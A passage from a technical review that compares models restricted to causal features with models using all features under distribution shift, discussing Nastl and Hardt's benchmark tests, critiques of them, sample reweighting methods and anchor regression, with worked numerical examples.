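The constrained model also benefited from a correct graph. Pichler and Hartig acknowledge that their approach assumes a known graph, and argue that scientific knowledge often reveals the directions of effects. For lung volume, the direction can be hard to determine. A measurement taken after a tumour has grown may be an effect of cancer, but one taken years earlier cannot be, and it might reflect damage that also raises the risk of cancer. In that case, leaving it out could discard useful information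 about a cause. If financial constraints also affected cancer by some route other than smoking and diet, the constrained model would no longer block every back-door path, and the relationships it learned could change in the trial too.

An earlier simulation in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning* supports one half of the result, that the causally correct model can be less accurate in-distribution. A feature X had an effect of 0.5 on the outcome, and a confounder had an effect of −1.5 on the outcome and 1 on X. The two features had a correlation above 0.9. Over 10,000 repetitions with 20 training cases each, the models had these average errors on held-out cases:

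| Model | Coefficient on X | Coefficient on confounder | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.109 |
| X only | −1.0 | – | 0.107 |
| Confounder only | – | −1.0 | 0.106 |
| Both features, ridge penalty | −0.32 | −0.59 | 0.106 |

The correct model had the highest error, though only by about 3%. It also used the most features, unlike the causal model in the lung cancer study, which dropped one. Pichler and Hartig did not test these models after a shift. If X were no longer correlated with the confounder, the two single-feature models would have the wrong coefficients for the new conditions. The model with X alone would predict that raising X lowers the outcome, when raising X actually increases the outcome.

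*Causal Inference and Machine Learning*, course material from the same research group, Theoretical Ecology, extends the argument to the choice of algorithm. In its example, a neural network again separates two correlated features, while a random forest divides its importance scores almost evenly between them. The course suggests that this separation should help when collinearity changes, but the example includes no data in which collinearity has changed.

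In a later conference abstract, *Inductive bias in Machine Learning Models*, Pichler and Hartig (2024) state the conclusion more cautiously, writing that causally constrained models "often exhibit lower generalization errors". They also apply it to forecasting under climate change, but they report no new test of either claim. Nastl and Hardt, who found no such benefit in the datasets they studied, argue that the burden of proof is on those who recommend causal methods to provide real benchmark datasets where these methods succeed.

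## Tests on real data from different populations

For each of 16 prediction tasks with real data, Nastl and Hardt trained models on one population and tested them on another. They compared models that used every feature with models that used only causal ones. The models with every feature did at least as well on every task. This is strong evidence against choosing causal features the way they did, at least in data of this kind. It is weaker evidence about changes in feature correlations, because the populations also differed in other ways.

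### The tasks and the features

Most of the tasks are yes-or-no predictions about a person, such as whether someone has diabetes, voted in a presidential election or earns at least $56,000 a year. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark that splits existing datasets into a training domain and a new domain, and two come from earlier work by Hardt and Kim. The new domain might be another region, people with a different type of health insurance, or schools missing from the training data.

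Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They labelled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue for. Their wider "arguably causal" set adds features that the outcome may also affect and features whose effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain. They labelled a feature anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.

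The diabetes task uses 1.4 million responses to a US health survey. Models learn from white respondents and then make predictions for all other racial groups. The 25 features fall into these groups:

| Group | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes, sex, marital status |
| Added in the arguably causal set | 13 | Income, body mass index (as a number and as a category), current smoking, fruit, vegetables, weekly drinks, binge drinking, exercise, days of poor physical health, days of poor mental health, time since last check-up, skipping a doctor because of cost |
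| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, time since last cholesterol test, stroke, heart disease, health insurance |
| Other | 2 | State, survey year |

Some of these labels are debatable. Marital status counts as causal because research links marital stress to diabetes, while health insurance counts as an effect because people with diabetes have a reason to get it. Body mass index is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can cause weight gain.

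The 25 features do not include age, although the risk of type 2 diabetes rises steeply with age. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease also become more common with age, so the anti-causal features partly stand in for this missing cause. A model restricted to causes loses the information they carry about age.

### Training and tuning

Nastl and Hardt fitted up to 23 methods to each set of features. Nine were general-purpose methods, including XGBoost and several neural networks, and eight were designed for robustness or for generalising to new domains. The other six were versions of five methods motivated by causal theory, such as IRM and REx, whose training objectives favour relationships that hold in every training domain. Eleven of the 23 need at least two sizeable training domains, which only eight tasks have.

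For each method, they tried 50 settings and chose among them by accuracy on held-out cases from the training domain, so this choice used no information about the new domain, as in many real deployments. They fitted 42,000 models for the main comparison. They also added the best published TableShift result for each task, which presumably gives the full set of features a slight advantage, because TableShift's models used all the features.

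### Accuracy in the new domains

Allowing for statistical error, in all 16 tasks models with all features had the highest accuracy in both domains, and models with the arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only the causal ones. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

The causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. The shift gap was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. The gap was smaller with causal features in only one task, hospital mortality, because the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In 15 tasks, the gaps with all features and with arguably causal features were indistinguishable.

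Nastl and Hardt present four tasks as representative. They chart the accuracies but don't print the values, so the ranges below come from the charts' scales and are approximate. Each range covers all three sets of features and a rule that always predicts the same outcome.

| Task | Training domain | New domain | Features: all, arguably causal, causal | Accuracy in new domain | Shift gap, in points |
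|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other racial groups | 25, 17, 4 | 82.5–83.5% | −5.0 to −4.2 |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or more | No diploma | 26, 21, 11 | 95–96% | −1.8 to −1.0 |
| Income | Eight US census divisions | New England | 23, 15, 4 | 60–80% | −8 to −2 |
| Hospital mortality | Other insurance or none | Medicare | 7,491, 1,445, 5 | 87–89% | −6 to −2 |

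The choice of features matters a lot for income but very little for diabetes. The averages that Reddy and colleagues later reported don't show this difference.

In the diabetes task, the constant rule loses 4.7 points of accuracy in the new domain, only because diabetes is more common there. The other models lose about as much, so most of their loss probably has the same cause. Accuracy also reveals little about how well a model predicts an uncommon outcome. A constant rule scores 50% on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy among people who have the outcome and the accuracy among those who don't. On this measure, the diabetes chart extends to only about 56%. A model that scored 56% by correctly classifying everyone without diabetes would find only 12% of the people who have it. Nastl and Hardt report that their conclusions also hold for balanced accuracy, but a task in which no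 model does much better than a constant rule can provide little evidence about which features generalise.

### Adding effects of the outcome

Five of the prediction tasks (income, unemployment, diabetes, hypertension and poverty) include anti-causal features. In theory, these features are the most worrying, because any change in how the outcome affects them distorts the model's predictions. Models that used only these features predicted no better than the constant rule in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

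Nastl and Hardt call this astounding, but part of the explanation may be that a feature that doesn't improve accuracy alone can improve it in combination with others. Suppose 13% of people have a disease, which is odds of 0.15. A risk factor triples the odds to 0.45, a probability of 31%, and a symptom also triples them. With either one alone, the best guess for everyone is still "no disease", so the model is no more accurate than one that always guesses "no disease". If the two are independent given disease status, a person with both has odds of 1.35, a probability of 57%, and the best guess for that person becomes "disease".

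The improvement also suggests that these relationships were stable enough across the domains to remain useful for prediction. High blood pressure, for example, is probably associated with diabetes in every racial group.

### Causal training methods and causal discovery

None of the six causal training methods beat ordinary methods trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them. Their accuracy usually fell between that of ordinary models trained on the causal features and that of ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. IRM was indistinguishable from one or both of these ordinary models in three tasks, and REx was in four. The causal methods may have learned something like the hand-picked causes, but Nastl and Hardt point out that weak predictive power could produce the same result.

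They also let algorithms look for the causes. Invariant causal prediction, the method of Peters and colleagues, searches for sets of features given which the outcome behaves the same way in every training domain. Nastl and Hardt could apply it to six tasks:

- In four (food stamps, income, college completion and hospital readmission), it rejected every set of features.
- In the voting task, it identified no causes.
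- In the unemployment task, it selected a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the past week.

Having worked in the past week is a consequence of employment status, so even the one positive result is doubtful. The four rejections are more informative because they suggest that no set of recorded features was invariant even among the training domains, contrary to a central premise of the case for causal prediction. But in samples this large (the income task had about 121,000 cases available for the search), a statistical test can reject invariance because of differences too small to affect predictions.

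Two older algorithms, PC and FCI, infer causal graphs from patterns of conditional independence. PC identified causes in four of 14 tasks and FCI in one. Both selected high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, but Nastl and Hardt classify it as an effect of diabetes. A newer algorithm, run on 1,000 cases, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. When PC, FCI or invariant causal prediction selected any features, models trained on them never did better than models trained on the arguably causal set.

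### Checks on the sorting

Because features can be sorted incorrectly by hand, Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after removing one feature at a time from the causal set, and after adding one at a time to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks and trained four of the strongest algorithms on them. In all but one task, no model trained on a reduced set was significantly more accurate in the new domain than one trained on the full set. But drawing random subsets is a weak way to search for a better set, because they usually leave out useful features along with any harmful ones.

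The exception was ASSISTments, in which models predict whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. The training data come from about 700 schools and the test data from ten others. Models did better without the feature recording which skill a question tests, even though the skill affects whether students get the answer right. Nastl and Hardt don't explain this result, but they note that the mix of skills differs greatly between the two groups of schools. The models may have seen too few examples of some skills to estimate their effects. If so, a feature that affects the outcome can still harm predictions when some of its values are rare in the training data.

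Nastl and Hardt also removed anti-causal and other non-causal features from the full set one at a time. In the income task, removing marital status, employer health insurance or a person's relationship to the head of the household noticeably reduced accuracy in New England. They suggest that several such features carry information about people's economic and social circumstances, which fits the argument that proxies help when the data lack some of the causes.

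### How strong a shift has to be

Nastl and Hardt also simulated an outcome with one causal feature, one anti-causal feature and one feature related to it only through other variables. They trained models on 1,000 cases and then shifted one variable at a time by 0 to 10 units. The model using all three features predicted best, except when a strong shift affected only the anti-causal feature. In that case, the model using only the causal feature did better.

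The earlier linear example, in which X1 causes Y, Y causes X2 and the full model predicts (X1 + X2)/2, shows why. If someone adds a constant *t* to one variable at deployment, the mean squared errors are:

| Variable shifted by *t* | Full model | Cause-only model |
|---|---|---|
| X1, the cause | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y, the outcome | 0.5 + *t*²/4 | 1 + *t*² |
| X2, the effect | 0.5 + *t*²/4 | 1 |

A shift in the cause, X1, passes through to Y and X2, so both models stay correct. A shift in Y itself harms the cause-only model more, because the other model can use X2, which reflects part of that shift. The cause-only model predicts better than the other model only when X2 itself shifts by more than 1.41 units, about 0.8 standard deviations of X2.

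Adding a constant to a variable in a linear system changes averages but not correlations. The linear version of this simulation therefore tests how well causal features predict when averages shift, and provides no evidence about collinearity shift.

### Limits of the comparison

The sets of causal features in the real tasks were often tiny. In the two tasks about intensive care patients, they contained 5 of 7,491 features: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. A model with only these features has no information about the patient's pulse, blood pressure or test results. In the income task, the causal features were age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours were only arguably causal, because income can also affect them.

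Under the theory, a model should use all the direct causes, and people's occupations and hours obviously help determine what they earn. The strict sets therefore test a more restrictive rule, which is to keep only the causes that nobody could dispute. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that this rule may exclude real causes, which is why they included the wider set.

The wider set has the opposite weakness of sometimes leaving out too few features. In five tasks, it contains more than 85% of the features, and for sepsis it contains 39 of 40. We can learn little about causal selection in general from adding the last one, which appears to identify the hospital. The most useful comparisons are for tasks such as income (15 of 23 features) and voting (36 of 54), where the wider set leaves out many features but still includes the main causes.

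In some tasks, the benchmark also separates domains by a cause of the outcome that it leaves out of the features, so there is no reason to expect the outcome to depend on the recorded causes in the same way in each domain. In the hypertension task, models learn from people of normal weight or below and make predictions for people who are overweight or obese. Body mass index is not among the 18 features, although Nastl and Hardt describe obesity as a cause of hypertension. In the unemployment task, the domains differ in education, which is also missing from the features.

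Including that cause as a feature would not solve the problem if it hardly varied in the training data. In the public coverage task, models learn from people without a disability and predict whether people with a disability have public health insurance. Three of the eight causal features are difficulties with hearing, vision and cognition. The US Census Bureau counts anyone who reports such a difficulty as disabled, so nobody in the training data has one, and a model cannot learn how these difficulties affect coverage.

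The tests are still relevant to practice, because analysts rarely have a complete list of causes and often have to predict for a population that differs in some unrecorded cause. For them, it is useful to know that models using all features predicted at least as well as models using only causal features across 16 varied tasks. The tests do not show what would happen if the theory's premises held.

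The tasks also do not isolate collinearity shift, so the results cannot show how the models would respond to a change in feature correlations alone. Nastl and Hardt report measures of covariate shift, concept shift and changes in how common the outcome is, but no separate measure of how feature correlations changed. Their covariate shift measure can reflect changes in averages and spread as well as correlations, and every task shows some concept shift by their measure.

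A researcher could answer that question with the same datasets by resampling held-out cases from the training domain according to their features only, for example by drawing more people whose education and income do not match. This would weaken the correlation between education and income without changing the outcome's distribution given all the features. For the full model, this would be a pure covariate shift, so any advantage of the constrained model would have to come from estimation errors such as spillover.

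### Unstable causes and stable non-causes

Machlanski and colleagues argue that the results provide little evidence about causal theory because the features labelled causal were not stable. They examined concept shift for individual features in three of the tasks where causal features did worst. In the income task, race and place of birth showed large concept shifts. In the public coverage task, age, cognitive difficulty and vision difficulty did too, as did income, which is arguably causal. Many features labelled neither causal nor arguably causal showed almost no shift.

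They conclude that either the causal labels were wrong or there were unmeasured confounders. They are not surprised that a model with all features did better, because it could use the stable non-causal ones. They also fault Nastl and Hardt for not checking stability before choosing features. Nastl and Hardt confirm that they analysed the shifts afterwards.

This is a plausible explanation of why the full models did well, but concept shift in one feature is poor evidence that the feature is not a cause. The theory implies stability only given all the direct causes together, not given each one alone. When the outcome is the sum of two causes plus noise and their correlation falls from 0.9 to 0, the slope on one cause alone falls from 1.9 to 1. That looks like concept shift, even though the outcome's relationship to the two causes together has not changed. If the charts relate the outcome to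 one feature at a time, as they appear to, a collinearity shift among real causes could produce the pattern that Machlanski and colleagues found.

The measure of concept shift is also hard to interpret. Across the 16 tasks, Nastl and Hardt report values from 0.01 for childhood lead to about 47 billion for length of stay in intensive care. Such large differences probably reflect the units and number of features as well as real changes in relationships. If so, a feature with a wide numerical range, such as income in dollars or a numerical code for place of birth, may show a larger shift than a yes-or-no feature simply because of its range. Some apparent shift is also unsurprising for vision and cognitive difficulty, because these difficulties do not occur in the training data.

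Checking stability first would also be difficult in practice, because comparing the relationship between features and outcome in the two domains requires outcomes from the new domain, which analysts often lack when they have to choose a model.

### An example with a reversed relationship

To show when causal features do help, Machlanski and colleagues generated data from the equation

$$y = a x + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

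where *x* is the causal feature, **r** is a list of features they call non-causal, and the noise has variance 1. In training, *s* is 1. They then tested linear regressions with *s* still at 1 and with *s* at −1. The model with all features predicted better in the first test, and the model with only *x* predicted better in the second.

The sizes are easy to work out if **r** is a single feature with *b* = 1, and both features have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The full model's mean squared error is 1 + (1 − *s*)², and the error of the model with only *x* is 1 + *s*²:

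| *s* at deployment | Full model | Model with only *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The model with only *x* predicts better once the relationship between *r* and the outcome weakens by more than half, so the example shows that leaving out an unstable feature can help.

It is a less convincing demonstration that using causal features helps. As written, the equation generates the outcome from both *x* and **r**, so the supposedly non-causal features are direct causes whose effect changes sign. The model with only *x* predicts better because it happens to omit the features whose effect reverses. If the effect of *x* reversed instead, with *a* = 1, the full model would have an error of 5 and the model with only *x* an error of 6.

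The example also keeps the correlations between features fixed. If only the correlation between *x* and **r** weakened, the model with only *x* would do worse and the full model would not, as in the earlier example of a model that leaves out a cause. Collinearity also reduces the benefit of the constraint when the relationship reverses. With the correlation fixed at 0.9 and *s* at −1, the errors are 5 for the full model and 4.43 for the model with only *x*, because *x* has absorbed most of the effect of **r**.

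### Where the two sides agree

In the original paper, Nastl and Hardt anticipate part of this criticism. They write that their findings do not contradict the theory, and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. They note that social scientists have long expected causal effects to vary between places. For instance, smaller classes seem to have improved results much more in Tennessee than in California.

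They also offer a simple reason for using all features. If the new domain contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, and the outcome's distribution for each kind is unchanged, the best possible predictor in one domain is also the best in the other. Modern methods often come close to that predictor on tabular data. A pure collinearity shift is a case of this kind, so the argument supports the unconstrained model in the situation that worries ecologists.

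Both sets of researchers thus accept that the causal features in these tasks were not invariant. Machlanski and colleagues want a fuller theory of which relationships are likely to change, while Nastl and Hardt recommend training the best possible model on everything available. For an analyst with similar data and no specific reason to distrust a feature, Nastl and Hardt's recommendation is better supported by the evidence.

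### Whether benchmarks contain the right shifts

A similar dispute concerns image benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that no method for generalising to new domains, including IRM and REx, systematically outperformed ordinary training on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets. But *Spawrious* (2023) points out that only one of DomainBed's seven datasets, ColoredMNIST, has explicit spurious correlations built in. Methods that avoid misleading associations offer little advantage if no such association changes at deployment.

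ColoredMNIST consists of handwritten digits with an artificial link between colour and label. In the standard version, the link is positive in two domains (+90% and +80%) and negative in the third (−90%). *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the baseline methods do well in the first two domains and poorly in the third. Adding a fourth domain at +70% left their worst accuracy far below their typical accuracy. Adding one at −80% instead brought the two much closer together, presumably because the training data now included a domain with a negative link. How robust a method seems therefore depends heavily on which domains the benchmark includes.

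Machlanski and colleagues cite the "spurious correlation reversal condition" from Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) to illustrate that a small shift may not remove the advantage of a model that relies on spurious correlations. Similarly, in the table for *s* above, the full model still predicts better at *s* = 0.7, although the relationship has weakened considerably.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested training methods designed for new domains on clinical data with artificially added shifts. These methods did significantly better than ordinary training only when the spurious correlation was extreme. In those cases, the ordinary model relied on the correlation completely and did worse than chance when it reversed. The specialised methods did better, but still fell well short of a model trained without the spurious correlation. Removing the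 misleading feature would bring an ordinary model close to that model's performance, so an analyst who knows which feature is misleading may gain more by removing it than by using a more complicated training method.

Benchmarks with built-in reversals show that causal constraints can help, but not how often they do, because the designers choose which relationship reverses. The natural population differences in TableShift are better evidence about what analysts usually face. But they probably under-represent deliberate changes, such as a new treatment policy or customers gaming an insurer's formula, where causal features should in theory have their clearest advantage.

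### Possible successes in medicine and elsewhere

*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction models* (2024) describes two ways to choose predictors from a causal graph. Piccininni (2020) keeps only the causes of the outcome. Lemmon and colleagues use either the outcome's direct causes and effects or its Markov blanket, a set of variables that makes all the others redundant for prediction. The review argues that causal selection produces simpler models and makes predictors less likely to vary between settings.

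Choosing a Markov blanket mainly removes redundant features, which reduces estimation error and spillover. Keeping only the causes also protects against changes in how the outcome affects other variables, but it discards symptoms and test results. A Markov blanket usually lacks this protection because it includes effects of the outcome. In the example where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, the blanket contains both features, so a model built on it is identical to the full model and fails in the same way when the link from Y to X2 changes.

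Nastl and Hardt mention some real cases that look more favourable to causal methods. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) report promising results on two image datasets, one of them photographs of wild animals. Their method uses a causally inspired training penalty rather than selecting among recorded features. In another case, Nestor and colleagues (2019) trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its information system in 2008, models that used the raw measurements became much less accurate, but models remained surprisingly robust if experts had first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity.

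Nastl and Hardt say this result supports causal modelling if the grouped measurements reflect causal relationships. A simpler explanation is that grouping kept the meaning of each feature constant when its label in the database changed. Experts' knowledge of what the features measured clearly helped, but that is different from knowing which features affect mortality.

In the 1990s, Cooper and colleagues used data from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients had such a low risk of dying that doctors could treat them at home. Patients with asthma appeared to have a lower risk than others. Caruana and colleagues later explained that hospitals sent these patients to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. They would not receive this treatment at home, so a model trained on the hospital data could recommend home treatment for people who need intensive care.

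Here treatment changes at deployment, and the two meanings of "causally constrained" lead to different models. Asthma affects the risk of death partly through the care it prompts. An analyst who uses the backdoor criterion to estimate the total effect of asthma leaves out intensive care, because it is a mediator, and so keeps the misleadingly low risk. If the analyst instead wants the direct causes of death, the model includes intensive care and could learn how dangerous pneumonia is for people with asthma who do not receive it, but only if the training data include enough of them.

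## Penalties and reweighting as alternatives to removing features

Removing a feature discards any useful information it would still carry at deployment. Several methods keep all the features and restrict how the model uses them, either by giving some training cases more weight or by adding a penalty to the training objective. Some of these methods need detailed causal knowledge, and others need none.

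### Weighting cases until the features are uncorrelated

The most direct response to collinearity is to remove it from the training data. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, do this with a procedure they call the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO). It has four steps:

1. Build artificial cases by drawing each feature's value at random from that feature's own column. Each feature keeps its distribution, but the features become independent.
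2. Train a classifier to distinguish the artificial cases from the real ones.
3. Weight each real case by the odds, according to the classifier, that it is artificial, and rescale the weights to average 1.
4. Fit an ordinary model, such as a linear regression, to the weighted real cases.

Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 equally often and have a correlation of 0.8. A perfect classifier that sees equal numbers of real and artificial cases gives these weights:

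| X1, X2 | Share of real cases | Share of artificial cases | Probability of being artificial | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 45% | 25% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0, 0 | 45% | 25% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 1, 0 | 5% | 25% | 0.83 | 5 |
| 0, 1 | 5% | 25% | 0.83 | 5 |

After weighting, each combination counts for a quarter of the data, and the correlation is zero.

This can help a model with the wrong functional form. Suppose the outcome averages 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, as with two drugs that work only in combination, and the analyst fits a regression without an interaction term. The unweighted regression predicts 0.95 when both features are 1, −0.05 when both are 0, and 0.45 for the mixed cases. It is nearly right for the common combinations and badly wrong for the rare ones. The weighted regression predicts 0.75, −0.25 and 0.25, so it misses by 0.25 everywhere. If the correlation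 then changes, the excess errors are:

| Correlation at deployment | Unweighted regression | Weighted regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (as in training) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| −0.8 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The weighted model is less accurate in-distribution but has the same error at every correlation. It predicts better once the correlation falls below half its training value. An interaction term would do better still, because it would remove the excess error of both models.

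The two regressions differ only in their intercepts here because the four cells are symmetric. In general, misspecification can also distort the coefficients, and collinearity makes this worse. Shen and colleagues consider an outcome that is linear in the features except for a deviation of at most δ. Even with unlimited data, the error in the coefficients can be as large as δ/γ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. For two features of variance 1, the maximum error is δ when they are uncorrelated, 3.2δ at a correlation of 0.9 and 10δ at 0.99.

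SRDO computes its weights from the features alone, without using causal knowledge or the outcome. It is meant for covariate shift and cannot protect a model against a change in how the outcome affects a feature. In the earlier toxin example, weights that depend only on the features leave the best prediction unchanged, so the weighted model fails in the same way as the unweighted one when a new instrument changes the laboratory reading.

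Shen and colleagues tested SRDO on simulated data with ten features in five correlated pairs. They trained at one correlation and tested at many. With a training correlation of 0.9, the root-mean-square errors were:

| Training cases | Least squares, average error | SRDO, average error | Least squares, standard deviation across tests | SRDO, standard deviation across tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
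| 500 | 1.382 | 1.385 | 0.153 | 0.126 |
| 2,000 | 1.613 | 1.384 | 0.263 | 0.150 |
| 10,000 | 1.574 | 1.269 | 0.243 | 0.093 |

The weights improved average accuracy only in the larger samples, and it is unclear why they helped there. In the equation Shen and colleagues printed, the deviation they added to the outcome is linear in the features. Given enough data, least squares would learn such a deviation even without the weights.

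They also trained models on the prices of houses built between 1900 and 1919 in King County, Washington, and tested them on houses built in later periods. SRDO had the lowest average error, and its advantage was in the four latest periods. But buyers may value the same features differently in newer houses, so this test does not isolate collinearity shift. SRDO's gain was moderate on data about how users of the WeChat app react to advertisements.

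*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to image classifiers. If most training photographs of dogs show them in water, a network may learn to recognise dogs partly by the water. The method learns a weight for each training image to reduce linear and nonlinear dependence between the network's internal features. It alternates between updating these weights and updating the network.

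### Why the weights become unstable

Reweighting relies heavily on rare cases. In the four-cell example, a tenth of the cases carry half the total weight. The variance of the fitted intercept rises by a factor of 2.8, as if the analyst had thrown away 64% of the data. With five independent pairs of such features, the factors multiply to about 165, so 1,000 weighted cases give an estimate of the intercept only as precise as six unweighted cases would.

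Continuous features can be worse. For two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the average squared weight under perfect decorrelation is

$$E[w^2] = \frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{1-4\rho^2}}$$

This is 1.4 at a correlation of 0.4 and infinite at 0.5 and above. A real classifier gives finite weights only because it decorrelates the features imperfectly. Shen and colleagues' proof that suitable weights exist assumes bounded weights, which rules out this case. Their simulations nevertheless used normal features with correlations of 0.5 and above.

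Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction*, learn the weights ten times from different random starting points and average the results. They found little further gain from averaging more than ten sets. Many different sets of weights can usually decorrelate the features, because there are far more cases than pairs of features. Yu and colleagues prove, for simplified versions of two reweighting methods, that an average of valid solutions is also valid. Averaging reduces the part of the error that comes from the random start, but it cannot correct a bias that all ten sets share.

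Their simulations come close to testing collinearity shift alone. They created each domain by selecting cases according to the features, which changes the feature correlations but not the outcome's distribution given the features. The outcome depended only on a group of "stable" features, mostly linearly but with one three-way product, and the remaining features were "unstable". Yu and colleagues note that some misspecification is necessary because otherwise an ordinary model would identify the stable features.

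The table gives average errors across the test domains for linear models. The last column is for SVI, an earlier method that alternates between reweighting and dropping features. Here, SVI also uses averaged weights.

| Training data | Least squares | SRDO | SRDO, averaged weights | SVI, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable features correlate at 0.9, 1,000 cases | 0.393 | 0.405 | 0.392 | 0.359 |
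| Stable features correlate at 0.9, 15,000 cases | 0.382 | 0.428 | 0.418 | 0.340 |
| Both groups correlate internally at 0.7, 1,000 cases | 0.602 | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.653 |
| Both groups correlate internally at 0.7, 2,000 cases | 0.602 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.439 |

Averaging improved on single sets of weights in all these settings, but reweighting did not always improve on least squares. In the second row, SRDO with averaged weights had a 9% higher error than least squares. Reweighting helped most when least squares had a large error. SVI, which removes features, had the lowest error in three of the four rows and the highest in the other.

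The gains were larger for neural networks trained on a nonlinear outcome. With 25,000 cases and the strongest bias in the training data, the average error was 0.498 for an ordinary network, 0.469 with SRDO and 0.201 with averaged weights. A nonlinear version of SVI reached 0.126 without averaging. Yu and colleagues also report that averaging helped on real data, including US census tasks in which they trained on Alabama or South Carolina and tested on the other 49 states.

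These results qualify the argument that an unconstrained model is safe under a pure collinearity shift. A misspecified model can lose accuracy under such a shift, and reweighting the training data or removing irrelevant features can recover some of it without a causal graph.

### Ordinary penalties against hidden confounding

Reweighting by features also leaves hidden confounding in place, because the weighted cases still contain the confounded relationship. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, shows that ridge and lasso penalties can sometimes reduce the resulting error in the coefficients, even with unlimited data. If many hidden causes affect the features and the outcome in random, unrelated ways, they distort the coefficients in the same pattern as noise in a small sample. The distortion is largest along combinations of features that hardly vary, where a ridge penalty shrinks coefficients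 most.

Cross-validation cannot set the strength of such a penalty. With unlimited training data, it would select no penalty, because the confounded coefficients predict best on the training distribution. Janzing instead estimates the strength of confounding from the direction of the fitted coefficients. The method needs no causal graph, but it relies on the random confounding assumption, and Janzing asks readers not to cite the result without mentioning its strong assumptions. If confounding is not random in this sense, the penalty may do more harm than good, since ridge also causes spillover between correlated features.

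### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, developed by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, uses a recorded source of variation, such as the date, the hospital or the laboratory batch, as an "anchor". The features, the outcome and the hidden variables must not affect the anchor, but the anchor may affect any of them. The analyst does not need to know the rest of the causal graph.

For coefficients *b*, let *R* be the residual, the outcome minus the prediction. Let *P*_A *R* be the part of the residual that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the hospital, this part is each hospital's average residual. Anchor regression chooses *b* to minimise

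$$E\left[(R - P_A R)^2\right] + \gamma\,E\left[(P_A R)^2\right]$$

The tuning parameter γ (unrelated to the eigenvalue above) sets the penalty on errors that vary with the anchor. At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. At γ = 0, the method ignores differences associated with the anchor. As γ grows, the method approaches two-stage least squares, the standard method for estimating causal effects with an instrument. If the anchor is a valid instrument, the estimate approaches the causal coefficient in this limit.

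Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, this objective equals the largest mean squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts act on the same variables as the anchor did in training, in the same proportions, and their squared size is at most γ times the anchor's average squared effect. A user who expects shifts twice as large as those in training would therefore set γ to 4.

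In their hidden-confounder example from earlier (causal coefficient 1, least squares 1.67), the anchor shifts the feature X up or down by 1. The solution for any γ is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which is 1.29 at γ = 5. If X shifts by *t* at deployment, the expected errors are:

| Shift *t* | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
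| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.22 | 4.76 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5 |

Anchor regression predicts best for shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5. Least squares is better for smaller shifts, and the causal coefficient is better for larger ones.

The method can also protect against some shifts in collinearity. Suppose two features each equal the anchor plus independent noise, and the anchor and both noise terms have variance 1. The features then have a correlation of 0.5. If the anchor's variance rises to 5 at deployment, the correlation rises to 0.83, and setting γ = 5 protects against this change. The method offers no such guarantee if the correlation changes for a reason unrelated to the anchor.

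Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They predicted rentals from four weather variables and used the date as the anchor. A γ of about 2 reduced the 90th percentile of daily error the most, by about 10% compared with least squares. They found this γ using the test data, so the figure is somewhat optimistic. On the easiest days, a γ below 1 was slightly better, as expected, because the method gives up a little accuracy on ordinary days to predict unusual days better.

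In practice, γ has to come from background knowledge or the training data. One option in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) is to leave out one training domain at a time and choose the γ with the lowest worst-case error on the omitted domains. This works only if future shifts resemble the differences between the training domains.

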